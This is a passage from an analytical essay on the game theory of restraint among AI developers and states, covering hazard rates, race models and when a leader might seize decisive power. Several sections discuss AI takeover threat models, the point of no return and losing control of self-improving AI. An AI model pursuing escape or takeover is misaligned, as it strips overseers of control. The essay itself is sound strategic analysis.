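With a prize of 20, restraint requires an L of at least 8.5. The threat of punishment is too weak at first but becomes sufficient after two quiet years, even though the yearly chance is still 13%, more than twice the limit for a constant hazard. The leader can tolerate this chance because the game will probably last a long time if the slower view is right. With a prize of 10, restraint requires an L of only 3.5 and holds from the start, although a constant hazard of 21.5% would rule it out. Someone unsure how fast AI is progressing would therefore underestimate how long the game is likely to last if they judged only by the chance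 of arrival next year.

This is a reason to look at the whole distribution and not just its median. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that lasting disagreement between experts should leave everyone with a wide range of dates. Ord's median for transformative AI is 2038, with about a one-in-five chance that it arrives within five years and a one-in-ten chance that it takes more than a century. These figures imply an average hazard of about 4% a year for the first five years, between 6% and 7% from then until 2038, and about 2% afterwards. A leader with these beliefs could show restraint throughout, even with a prize of 20 and a q of 1, because the lower hazard after 2038 offsets the higher hazard before it.

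An earlier forecast by Kokotajlo, which Ord divides by US presidential term, has a similar shape. It gave AI that matches top human experts a 28% chance of arriving in the current term, 35% in the next and 13% in the one after that. The yearly hazard, which is the chance that this AI arrives in a given year if it hasn't already, rises from about 11% in the current term to 15% in the next, then falls to 10%. Because the rise is temporary, it weakens restraint less than a permanent one would.

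A firm latest date has the opposite effect. Ord quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who wrote in early 2025 that AI comparable to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would almost certainly arrive no later than 2030. Suppose a leader spreads a 95% chance of arrival evenly over four years and expects it to take much longer otherwise. The hazard rises from 24% in the first year to 31% in the second, 45% in the third and 83% in the fourth. The leader becomes less worried only if the deadline passes without such AI arriving. If everyone openly shared this belief without the remaining 5% of doubt, the fourth year would be a known last round.

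The expected date of AGI can recede. On Metaculus, the median forecast in February 2026 was two years later than it had been a year before, so the median wait had grown from about six years to seven. The average yearly chance of AGI over that wait fell from about 11% to 9%. However, users may have been responding to more than the absence of AGI, and other evidence can quickly reverse such a change, as it did later in 2026.

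### News that raises the hazard

Early in the year the evidence pointed towards slower progress. In February Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) reported in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on measurable quantities was at about 65% of the pace predicted in *AI 2027*, their group's scenario in which AI development runs out of control. They later revised the figure to 75%. At 65%, the scenario's rapid rise from automated coding to superintelligence would take place between late 2027 and mid-2029 instead of entirely within 2027.

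By April their forecasts had moved the other way. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) report that Kokotajlo's median date for a system that could replace all of a company's software engineers had shifted from late 2029 to mid-2028. One reason was that the length of software tasks AI could complete seemed to be doubling every four months rather than every five and a half. Kokotajlo had also lowered his estimate of the task length such a system would need to manage, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that further evidence had shortened their timelines only slightly.

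A much larger change came in November. After three months inside Anthropic, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that the company was progressing about twice as fast as in the past and that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues infer that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even under their most aggressive model, the chance of such a large speed-up by November was less than 4%.

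Before the METR report, Kokotajlo put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher arriving before 2029 at 50%, or about 25% a year. After the report, everyone in the group thought it would probably arrive in 2027, which implies a yearly chance of at least 45%. If its arrival were certain to end the game, the effective discount factor would drop from 0.71 to about 0.52, just above the critical value for the ordinary prize.

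Patel had expected superintelligence to take most of a decade but now expects it by 2030 (*The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, 2026). Besides the METR report, Patel cites rapid advances in fields such as mathematics, where answers are easy to check, and argues that AI research may be next.

In the example of the two views, each quiet year makes the slower view about 1.6 times more likely relative to the faster one, so five quiet years multiply the odds by 11. A single finding that is 11 times as likely on the faster view would cancel the effect of all five years and raise the hazard from 6% back to 21.5%. Measured gains in the speed of AI research could be such evidence, because the faster view depends on AI speeding up its own development.

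Leaders are likely to see such evidence first. Mowshowitz argues that the METR report should not have surprised anyone who had listened to what Anthropic and OpenAI said about their own pace. The companies' leaders already had the underlying figures, so they may have raised their estimates of the hazard months before outsiders did.

News can also change q. If governments gained the power to inspect the strongest systems and halt their use, q would fall, and restraint could last even if arrival became more likely. If a developer showed that it could operate without most of its staff, q would rise even if nobody changed their forecast of when AI will arrive.

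### A race that may end in any round

So far, the leader's prize has been the same whether AI arrives this year or much later. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) connects the prize to the time of arrival. In each round of this RAND model, two countries choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that neglects risk. With probability p, AGI does not arrive in that round, each country receives an interim return from ordinary AI progress, and they play again. With probability 1 − p, AGI arrives, the game ends, and the final payoff depends on what both countries did in that round.

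The country that gets AGI first receives A, and the other receives a smaller amount B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. Acceleration by either country also reduces both payoffs by c when AGI arrives, to account for dangers such as misuse or loss of control.

Abraham and colleagues don't give the payoffs numerical values. This example uses A = 300, B = 50, x = 10% and c = 10. The average of A and B, M, is then 175, and the edge from accelerating alone, g, is (0.5 − x)(A − B) = 0.4 × 250 = 100. The interim returns can be the same as in the running example.

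| Choices in the round | Interim return if AGI does not arrive | Final payoff if AGI arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep to the baseline | C = 3 | M = 175 |
| A country accelerates alone | F = 5 | M + g − c = 265 |
| A country keeps to the baseline alone | E = 0 | M − g − c = 65 |
| Both accelerate | D = 1 | M − c = 165 |

Suppose each country follows a trigger strategy, keeping to the baseline until either accelerates and then accelerating for ever. The value V of lasting restraint satisfies

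V = (1 − p)M + p(C + V), so V = M + pC/(1 − p).

In the same way, the value of a race in which both accelerate from now on is

W = M − c + pD/(1 − p).

A country that breaks restraint accelerates alone for one round. If AGI arrives in that round, it gets M + g − c. If not, it gets F and then faces the race, so its total is

(1 − p)(M + g − c) + p(F + W).

Restraint holds if V is at least this large. Substituting for V and W and cancelling the common terms leaves

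c + p(C − D)/(1 − p) ≥ (1 − p)g + p(F − D).

The left-hand side is what a country loses in a permanent race, and the right-hand side is what it gains by being the only one to accelerate in the first round.

If p is 95%, the left-hand side is 10 + 38 = 48 and the right-hand side is 5 + 3.8 = 8.8, so restraint holds. If p is 70%, the left-hand side falls to 14.7, the right-hand side rises to 32.8, and restraint fails. A higher hazard weakens restraint by leaving fewer rounds in which to punish a breach, as in the simpler model, and also by making AGI more likely to arrive while the country that broke restraint is still ahead.

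The threshold in this example is a chance of about 17% that the game ends each round. Abraham and colleagues do not discount later payoffs separately. If we do, with patience of 0.95, the threshold falls to about 14%. That is above the average yearly chance implied by Erdil's forecast of an explosion and well below the one implied by Kokotajlo's, but the exact figure depends on payoffs invented for the example.

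The shared cost c can also sustain restraint without future dealings. If c exceeds g, a country that expects the other to keep to the baseline does best by doing the same, even if AGI is certain to arrive in this round. Acceleration by both countries is still an equilibrium, so each needs to trust the other. A leader who sincerely believes that haste could be disastrous may therefore hold back even in the final round, when the other country can no longer punish acceleration.

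Punishment, by contrast, matters a great deal when c is small. Abraham and colleagues also consider countries that choose one pace for the whole game and cannot respond to each other. Restraint then requires

(g − c)(1 − p)/p < C − F.

Even with p at 95%, the baseline would have to yield 4.7 more per interim round than accelerating alone, but in the example it yields 2 less.

Abraham and colleagues assume that the chance of AGI arriving stays constant, though they acknowledge that accumulated research could raise it over time. They also assume that AGI will arrive eventually and that the two countries have the same payoffs and information. As in RAND's other model of this race, the players are states, not companies.

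Two further simplifications concern acceleration. First, it improves a country's chance of being first only in the current round, so a country that has raced for five years has no lead over one that starts today. Second, it does not bring AGI closer. If it did, breaking restraint would shorten the time in which the other side could punish it, and the limit on the hazard would be even lower.

The assumption that both sides share the same beliefs may be the least realistic, because forecasts differ so widely. Suppose one side expects a 10% yearly chance of arrival and the other expects 28%. In the example, the first side would keep to the baseline if it trusted the second to do so, but the second would accelerate anyway. Once the first side knows the other's forecast, its own longer timeline no longer gives it a reason to hold back.

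## Whether anyone could recognise the last decisive move

In RAND's model of the race to AGI, the game ends in the round when AGI arrives, and both countries can tell that it has ended. A real leader may have no such sign. The last decisive move is the last action that settles who holds power while others can still respond. Someone who plans to keep their agreements until the end, and break them only then, has to identify that move while there is still time to make it.

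### Three dates

Three dates that people often treat as one can be far apart: the arrival of transformative AI, the point of no return (after which others cannot reverse the outcome), and the moment when somebody realises that this point is near. Suppose a developer finishes a system in March that could do most people's jobs. In June the developer's leader uses it to take control of the country's computing centres, and nobody can later break that control. The staff work out in the autumn what happened, and the economy changes only the following year. The last decisive move came in June, when life outside the company still looked much the same.

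The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term decisive strategic advantage for a lead in technology and other resources large enough to let its holder dominate the world completely. Whoever has one no longer needs to fear punishment, so the last decisive move is the one that secures it. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note, argues that if AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, progress will probably come mainly from software and be very fast, which makes it more likely that one company or government gets such an advantage. If automation comes later, progress will probably be slower and institutions will have more warning. Short timelines may therefore bring the last decisive move sooner and leave people less time to recognise it.

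Kokotajlo argues in *The date of AI Takeover* that the point of no return may also come before any visible takeover, and gives three examples. In the first, a developer has safely contained a superhuman AI, but nobody knows how to make such systems share human goals, and rivals are about to release their own and cannot be dissuaded in time. In the second, much weaker AI is earning so much money that political opposition to slowing down has become too strong to overcome. In the third, AI is good at persuasion and little else, but it has made politics so tribal that nobody in power takes the risk seriously.

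Kokotajlo was writing for people trying to reduce the risks of AI, who run out of time when they can no longer change the course of events. The same reasoning applies to the staff, investors and officials who restrain a leader. Nobody seizes power in any of the three examples, so a point of no return can pass without anyone making a last decisive move. Kokotajlo adds that influence might decline gradually over several years and that the loss may already have begun. If so, any single date is only an approximation, and a leader who waits for an unmistakable last move may never see one.

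### Why the moment may pass unnoticed

*There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2017) gives the best-known argument that nobody will get a clear signal. Smoke under a door is better evidence of fire than an alarm, because most alarms are false. But people who see smoke look at each other, and if nobody else moves, they are afraid of seeming foolish. Yudkowsky describes an experiment in which students in a room filling with smoke acted 75% of the time when alone, and were slower to act when others were present. An alarm solves this problem by making the danger common knowledge.

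Yudkowsky thinks that no event will do this for AGI. *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?* lists some of the candidates that people have proposed, including winning at chess and Go, passing a Turing test, creating art and driving a car. AI has now done all of these, and none convinced people in general that AGI was imminent, because they had never agreed beforehand on what would count. Yudkowsky also argues that major inventions have often seemed decades away five years before they appeared, even to some of the scientists closest to them. A MetaFilter reader objected that AI had the opposite problem, because people had been saying it was ten years away for longer than the reader had been alive. That is true, but decades of false alarms also make a real one harder to recognise.

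This argument explains why the public may react late. It applies much less to a leader considering a breach, because the leader doesn't need permission to act on what they see. A leader reading secret test results is more like the student alone in the room. The lack of a fire alarm may therefore slow the people who would punish a breach without slowing the leader.

The leader does face a different obstacle, because the last decisive move depends on how far everyone else has got. Developers keep their strongest models to themselves for months. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could argue that nothing had changed apart from one jump with Mythos. The acceleration becomes clear only when the unreleased models are included. On 27 September the writer Ramez Naam (2026), in *Where's the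 "intelligence explosion"?*, made the sceptic's case about self-improving AI. Less than six weeks later, METR reported that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. A rival developer knows its own unreleased models but has to guess at Anthropic's, as Naam did.

### What insiders can measure

People inside a developer have much better evidence than this. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they averaged from 2021 to 2025, but that AI could not yet develop its own successor unaided. METR's study of Anthropic is the best evidence of how clearly insiders could recognise a sudden acceleration of research from such figures.

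METR relied partly on an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that much of the evidence Anthropic made METR withhold had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very unsure how to put it together.

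Anthropic had even agreed with itself in advance on what would count as an alarm. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes the threshold in its safety policy: overall progress twice as fast as the fastest pace it had sustained before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. Yet people with access to the same company's data, or to summaries of it, could not agree on whether it had got there:

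| Source | Had AI doubled the pace? |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's public report, August | Not yet |
| Anthropic's private version of that report | Probably just under, but plausibly over |
| METR's calculation from one indicator in the private version | 1.97 times |
| Anthropic's filing to go public, a few days before METR's report | "May imminently meet" the threshold |
| Cotra, after reading METR's public report | Yes |

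The August figures come from Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early warning threshold. All these people saw that research was speeding up, but they differed over when it had passed a particular line. A leader with this sort of evidence could probably tell that the end was getting closer, but not that it would come next month.

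Staff impressions are even less useful. Brinsa reports that, in informal polls, Anthropic's employees said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. In May, METR (2026) had already found that an earlier staff survey provided little information about the overall risk, partly because of its small sample and the framing of its questions.

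Cotra finds the figure of 12 less absurd than it sounds. AI improves through more computing power and better methods, so if computing power grows at its old rate, methods must improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. If researchers' work and computing power for experiments matter equally in finding those methods, the work must speed up by the square of that, or four to nine times. New ideas also get harder to find, so Cotra estimates that the speed-up needed at present is about tenfold. If such gains compound, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

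Even with a perfect measurement of research speed, a leader would know only how soon powerful AI is likely to arrive. The leader would also need to know whether a rival is further ahead and whether courts, governments and employees could respond after that arrival, and no benchmark measures either. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure. Insiders may therefore have the least reliable measurements at the time they most need good ones.

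### Google DeepMind in autumn 2026

Three quite different impressions of Google DeepMind's progress emerged within eleven weeks. The first came on 13 September, when cnBeta's *Google被传接近实现“递归自我改进”突破 AI行业减速呼声引发新争议* (2026) described unconfirmed talk that the lab was close to recursive self-improvement, the feedback loop behind an intelligence explosion.

By contrast, Google's safety report on its new model, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), stated in October that the lab had found no significant speed-up from AI in its own progress. Its internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and the lab attributed the new model's above-trend score to more computing power and organisational investment.

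In an interview published on 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor behind the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

The last two statements may both be true. Google released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November, so AI may have begun to help more during those weeks. Or AI may have been a major factor all along without speeding anything up, if research was getting harder and the lab needed AI just to keep its pace. Kavukcuoglu also had a commercial reason to sound confident. Morris (2026) reports in *«ديب مايند»: نماذجنا للذكاء الاصطناعي تطور نفسها* that Alphabet, Google's parent company, had lost half a trillion dollars of market value in one day in October, after investors balked at its spending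 on AI. In the same interview, Kavukcuoglu told Morris that the lab had not become good overnight, and that bets it had made six or seven months earlier had paid off one by one.

A rival following the news would have raised its estimate of DeepMind's progress in September, lowered it in October and raised it again in November, without ever learning whether the pace had changed. This supports the view that outsiders could not recognise the last decisive move, since judging one company's recent pace is a much easier task.

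DeepMind's own managers had better information, but it also supported conflicting conclusions. The News International reports that the share of code changes with about 75% AI involvement rose from 44% in April to 91% in September, though people still had to guide or contribute repeatedly to 88% of changes. An engineer who watched the first figure would have seen a dramatic change within five months, while a manager who watched the capability index would have seen steady progress. Internal measurements can therefore produce false alarms as well as true ones, and a leader eager to act could easily pick the measure that seemed to justify it.

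### How sure a leader has to be

None of this would matter much if a leader had to be certain before breaking restraint. Let m be the leader's belief that the present move is the last to which others could respond, and let V be the loss from later punishment if it is not. A breach gains T − R immediately and costs V with probability 1 − m, so it pays when

T − R > (1 − m)V, which is the same as m > 1 − (T − R)/V.

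Suppose that if others can still respond, they will do so for nine more rounds on average, and that punishment lowers a patient leader's payoff by 2 in each round, as in the running example. Then V is 18. The table also shows the harsher case in which others can hold the leader to −10 per round. That is 13 less per round than under mutual restraint, so V is 117.

| Loss from punishment, V | Prize 5 | Prize 10 | Prize 20 |
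|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 89% | 61% | 6% |
| 117 | 98% | 94% | 85% |

With the ordinary prize, the leader must be about 89% sure that this is the last decisive move before it abandons restraint. Hardly anyone could be that sure on evidence like Anthropic's or DeepMind's, so fuzzy thresholds, secret rivals and conflicting measurements help preserve restraint. With a prize of 20 and the milder punishment, the same uncertainty doesn't help, because the leader will abandon restraint if it sees even a 6% chance that this is the last move. A leader who cannot recognise the last decisive move can hardly be 94% sure that this isn't it.

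Most leaders who acted on so small a suspicion would be wrong. At the threshold, about 17 breaches in 18 would come while others could still respond, and the leader would face the consequences. The public would suffer from the breach whether or not the leader was right. Harsh penalties raise the required belief from 6% to 85%, even for the large prize, provided the leader expects that courts and governments could impose them.

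The formula also covers the gradual loss of influence that Kokotajlo describes. In that case there may be no last move to suspect, and m can stay at zero, but V shrinks as others lose their power to punish. With a prize of 20, a breach is worthwhile as soon as V falls below 17. A decline from 18 to just under 17 is small enough that the leader and everyone else might miss it. With the ordinary prize, V would have to fall below 2.

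### The value of waiting

The calculation so far leaves out the option of waiting. A leader who holds back this year may get another chance next year, with better evidence. A leader who breaches too early loses that chance as well as the benefits of mutual restraint, because others stop trusting that leader.

Suppose that when the last decisive move comes, the leader will recognise it with probability r and break restraint then. For a patient leader, the cost of acting too early rises from V to V + r(T − R), and a breach now pays only when

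m > 1 − (T − R)/(V + r(T − R)).

With V at 18, this gives the following thresholds:

| Chance of recognising the last move later, r | Prize 5 | Prize 10 | Prize 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 89% | 61% | 6% |
| 50% | 89% | 67% | 36% |
| 100% | 90% | 72% | 51% |

Waiting matters a great deal when the prize is large, but hardly at all when it is small. With a large prize, leaders who trust their own instruments to identify the decisive moment have a selfish reason to behave well for longer, while those who fear missing it have a reason to act on slight suspicions. The patient leaders are no safer in the end, because they are only waiting for the last round, like Ana, the partner who privately knew her leaving date.

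Acting early has another drawback if the technology is not ready. If half of all premature attempts fail and gain nothing, a prize of 20 is worth only 10 on average, and the threshold with no chance of later recognition rises from 6% to 61%. A leader who can see that the company's systems still make frequent mistakes, or still depend on the staff who would have to be betrayed, therefore has good reason to wait, though that reason gets weaker with each new model.

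### Moving first out of fear

Waiting is worth much less if somebody else may make the last decisive move in the meantime. Let f be the chance that a rival takes lasting control if the leader waits, and let D be what the leader would lose by it. If moving first is sure to prevent this, a breach pays when

T − R + fD > (1 − m)V.

Suppose a leader faces only the ordinary prize of 5 and is certain that others could still punish a breach, so m is zero. If V is 18 and D is 100, which is worth about 33 rounds of mutual restraint, the condition becomes 2 + 100f > 18. A fear of just over 16% is then enough to make the leader break restraint. This leader has no wish to dominate anyone, and would have to be 89% sure that the move was the last to break restraint for gain alone. With a prize of 20, a fear of just over 1% would be enough.

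This kind of fear is also self-reinforcing. If one developer thinks that another's fear is close to 16%, it should expect that developer to move soon, which raises its own fear. An unconfirmed rumour like September's about DeepMind could start the process even if the lab was making no unusual progress. Heller's players, who faced a real end date, kept breaking restraint earlier to stay ahead of opponents with longer foresight. Developers could do the same even if the date they feared was imaginary. Forethought thinks that war between great powers may be especially likely in the years just before superintelligence, and that this danger might pass once one country has a decisive advantage or several use AI to negotiate a stable division of power.

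However, pre-emption makes sense only if it is likely enough to work. A developer that drops its safety commitments to get ahead does not disable its rivals, and may push them to drop theirs too. If moving first has only an even chance of preventing the rival's takeover, the probability of a takeover needed to justify it in the example doubles to 32%. Sabotage or seizing the rival's computers might be more effective, but would also bring harsher punishment from any government still able to act.

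cnBeta reports that, as progress sped up in 2026, Anthropic's chief, Dario Amodei, called for slower development and offered outside evaluators almost the same access as employees, and OpenAI expressed support for similar reviews. These public responses were not pre-emptive, but critics suspected that the large developers wanted rules that smaller rivals could not afford to follow. The statements are also weak evidence of restraint, since a leader preparing to move first would have every reason to make them.

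Outside evaluation can do more than statements to reduce fear, if it shows a developer that its rivals are further behind than it supposed. METR's visit to Anthropic had the opposite effect, because it revealed faster progress than most observers had expected. Rivals also had to guess at the causes, because Anthropic withheld most of the key evidence to avoid helping other developers catch up. They learned that its progress was accelerating but not how long this was likely to last. To calm a rival, evaluators would have to establish whether anyone at the company could use its strongest systems to take control before others could stop them, which is a narrower question than how fast its research is moving.

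## Whether belief in short timelines is enough to weaken restraint

The hazard in the model is an estimate, because a leader has to decide before anyone knows when transformative AI will arrive. Only the leader's own estimate can affect that decision. The true hazard matters afterwards, when it becomes clear whether others can still respond.

Suppose the true yearly hazard is 2%, but a leader with patience 0.95 believes it is 20% and will stay there. The prize is 10. The leader expects about 3.2 discounted rounds of punishment, with a loss of 2 in each, and so breaks restraint, expecting to gain 7 and lose about 6. At the true hazard, the expected punishment is 13.5 discounted rounds, for a loss of 27. The others lose the benefits of mutual restraint for just as long, even though their own estimates were right.

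Karl Mueller of RAND, writing in a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, doesn't expect AGI before the 2030s. But he thinks that for deterrence, the actual rate of progress matters less than what government decision-makers believe about it. For example, a state might attack a rival's data centres to stop a weapon the rival could never have built.

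If the belief is false, the people who can punish a breach are still there, and they can dismiss the leader, go to court or rebuild the safety team. But some damage will outlast the mistake. Under a trigger strategy, restraint never returns, even if the leader admits the error a year later, and real rivals who dropped a safety commitment in response may not readopt it. A false belief can also become closer to true, because developers who race in the expectation of powerful AI may make it arrive sooner.

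### Believing, suspecting and knowing

A leader who privately expects a short future, when nobody else does, is in the same position as insiders with a private warning. The belief does no damage until the leader acts on it. The others still show restraint, which makes a breach profitable, but they are also still willing to punish one.

Suspicion can weaken restraint before timelines are short. Suppose Carla and Dan lead rival developers. Both have patience 0.95 and believe in a hazard of 2%, so neither has short timelines, and each would lose 27 if restraint collapsed. As in Salmi's set-up, a player who holds back while the other breaks restraint loses as much as a player gains by breaking restraint against a rival who holds back. With a prize of 20, Carla does better by 10 if she and Dan both hold back than if she breaks restraint. But if he breaks it while she holds back, she does worse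 by 17. She should therefore hold back only if she is at least 17/27, or 63%, sure that he will too.

| Prize | Advantage of holding back if the rival does too | Cost of holding back if the rival does not | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25 | 2 | 7% |
| 10 | 20 | 7 | 26% |
| 20 | 10 | 17 | 63% |

Now suppose Dan does not expect AI soon, but Carla thinks there is a 40% chance that he does and will break restraint. She is then only 60% sure that he will hold back, so with a prize of 20 she breaks restraint herself.

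Now suppose Carla has no such suspicion, but Dan thinks there is a 40% chance that she does. He must then expect her to break restraint with a probability of 40%, so he breaks it first, even though neither of them has short timelines or thinks the other does. With a prize of 10, both would hold back, because they would need far less than 60% confidence in each other's restraint.

Rivals have good reason for such suspicions. Company leaders may exaggerate how soon AGI will come, so a rival can't easily tell how much of their own forecasts they believe. A denial wouldn't help much, because a leader planning a breach would also claim to expect a long future.

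If the belief is public, everyone knows that the others hold it. If they all accept a lasting hazard of 20%, restraint fails at once for any prize of 10 or more, and if they agree on a latest date, restraint can unravel backwards from that date. But a public belief also lets governments pass laws, staff insist on better protection for whistleblowers, and rivals open talks about a danger they no longer have to guess at. It is also much easier to test against the evidence than a private suspicion.

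In a collection edited for RAND, Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage disagree about which situation is worse. Kreps, as Kreps and colleagues summarise the argument, thinks the main danger is a long, ambiguous period before AGI in which states misjudge each other, so faster and more open progress could be safer. Brundage replies that fast progress is itself the problem, because rivals are already cutting corners on safety. The example of Carla and Dan supports Kreps on ambiguity but not on speed, because a shorter future would raise the confidence each of them needs.

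### Why the race might be impossible to restrain

The best-known argument that short timelines undermine agreements comes from *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay series by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. In the chapter "The Free World Must Prevail", he calls hopes for a safety treaty between the United States and China fanciful. He argues that by the time both governments took AI seriously enough to sign one, they would also have realised that falling a few months behind could mean staying behind for good. Any arms control arrangement would then be "extremely unstable", because each country would have an incentive to race ahead and would fear that the other would do so.

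Aschenbrenner combines a very large prize with a very short future. The words in brackets describe the problem that Carla and Dan had. The size of the prize depends on how quickly a lead in AI would become a military one. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. He compares the result to the Gulf War of 1991, in which a coalition with weapons a few decades ahead of Iraq's lost 292 soldiers and killed at least 20,000. The lead might even let a country destroy a rival's nuclear forces before the rival could use them.

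A country can build a nuclear weapon and leave it in a silo, where it deters others from using theirs. Hunter Ash, whom *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes at length but disagrees with, argues that building AGI and using it as a weapon are the same act, so a country that has held back has nothing to retaliate with. No nuclear power can count on surviving a war it starts against another, but whoever built AGI first might reasonably expect to survive and prosper if it reliably followed their orders.

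Aschenbrenner does not conclude that the leading country should abandon caution. He argues that a country two years ahead could stop for six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion to make its systems safe without losing its lead, while a country two months ahead could not. On this view, restraint comes from having a secure lead, and the leader then imposes it on everyone else. But that gives each side a reason to seek the lead.

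In the same RAND collection, the political scientist James Fearon doubts that the prize is so large. He argues that AGI would not give anyone a reliable way to disarm a nuclear power, because the attacker could never test the plan under real conditions and the defender could use decoys or other ways of delivering its weapons. If he is right, AGI would give a government much less power over China or the United States than Aschenbrenner fears. But nuclear weapons would not help a company's staff against their own chief executive, so this objection does little to reduce the power that someone could gain within a country.

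### If racing is dangerous for the winner too

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) uses Aschenbrenner's own assumptions to argue that the more power superintelligence would give the winner of a race, the more dangerous it is to race. If superintelligence would let one country dominate the others, a rival that saw it coming would have reason to go to war before it was finished. To outrun every competing project, the system would have to improve extremely fast, which is also when its builders would be most likely to lose control of it. If they kept control, the few people who held it would have the same advantage over their own democracy as over foreign armies.

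They conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each country would rather hold back if the other does, and races only if it expects the other to race. In their example, each gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. To fit their argument, a country that races alone must get 2 and the one that held back 0 (their table has these two figures reversed). A country should then hold back if it thinks there is at least a one-ninth (about 11%) chance that the other will. It would do so even in a last round, as in RAND's model when the shared danger is large.

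In a much less comforting example from the same paper, the United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control, but that there is a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States holds back. Either outcome would be a disaster, so the United States builds. To hold back, it would have to be 90% sure that China would too. Both examples are consistent with the theory, but this one requires eight times as much trust as the other, and the difference comes entirely from how the countries compare the dangers.

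*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* makes this comparison explicit. Let p be the chance that whoever builds superintelligence first loses control of it, W the value of winning and D the harm if control is lost. If neither side builds, both get 0. A side that builds alone gets W with probability 1 − p and loses D with probability p, so it prefers a mutual pause when

pD > (1 − p)W, which is the same as p > W/(W + D).

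If losing control would be nine times as bad as winning would be good, the threshold is 10%. If it would be only equally bad, the threshold is 50%. The harm from losing the race to the other side doesn't affect this threshold, because neither side loses the race while both pause. It does affect how much trust a pause requires. The post assumes that the loser loses as much as the winner gains, so each side must be at least (1 − p)W/(pD) sure that the other will pause. If D is nine times W, that is 63% when p is 15% and 44% when p is 20%.

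*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* notes that Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the danger at 10% or more. This offers limited reassurance, because 10% is exactly where the example changes from one kind of game to the other, and at that point a pause requires certainty that the rival will pause too. A commenter on the post adds that leaders who expect superintelligence to cure ageing may feel that they could die because of a delay. If that doubled W for them, the threshold would rise from 10% to 18%.

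Short timelines therefore have two opposite effects on a leader who takes this danger seriously. They leave less time for punishment, which weakens restraint, but also less time to learn how to control the systems, which raises p and gives the leader a reason of their own to slow down. If the leader expects powerful AI soon but is confident of controlling it, short timelines only weaken restraint.

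### People who can punish now

Staff and investors may not share a leader's belief in short timelines. If they expect the company to need them for another twenty years, they have a strong reason to act against a breach today, and the leader has to deal with their response until the endpoint arrives. Whether this is enough to restrain the leader depends on how much staff and investors can do in that time.

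If the prize is 20 and a leader believes the hazard is 30% a year, the leader would gain 17 immediately by abandoning restraint and lose only about 4 in total to ordinary punishment. With the harsher punishment of −10 a round, the expected loss rises to about 26 and restraint holds. The harsher punishment can sustain restraint up to a hazard of about 40% a year, compared with 6% under ordinary punishment. But this works only if the leader thinks the punishers don't share this pessimism about the future.

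Investors have this kind of hold over developers. The five largest American technology firms spent $380 billion on capital projects in 2025, and forecasters expected about twice that in 2026, according to *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026). The firms risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow to match. A developer that needs this much money every year has to keep its backers' confidence, however little time its leader thinks is left. But backers waiting for those profits may punish a developer for slowing down and care much less if it skips a safety test.

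### How a long future can delay agreement

Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, shows that a longer future can hinder restraint as well as help it. Before two countries can keep an agreement, they have to settle its terms, and there are usually several possible agreements that both would prefer to none. One may want to limit the number of missiles and the other their size. If they expect the terms to last for decades, it is worth holding out for years to get the terms they prefer.

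In one version of Fearon's model, two states must choose between two deals, and neither knows how much delay hurts the other. The expected wait before they agree is about 1.08 divided by the yearly discount rate, or about 11 years at a rate of 10%. If adding a hazard to the discount rate, as in the repeated game, brings the total to 30%, the expected wait falls to less than four years. These figures are only illustrative, since real negotiators can offer compromises, and Fearon notes that the theory then gives no clear answer about delay.

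Short timelines may bring rival developers to an agreement faster, but they also make the agreement harder to enforce. The best time to negotiate may be when the leaders feel some urgency but still expect to deal with each other for enough years to care about keeping their word.

Fearon's account also suggests that serious haggling over terms is a sign that states expect to be able to enforce the result. When they think the future is too short, or that they could not detect cheating, they have little reason to haggle. They will instead discuss how monitoring might work, sign vague commitments for political reasons, or not negotiate at all.

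### What investors do

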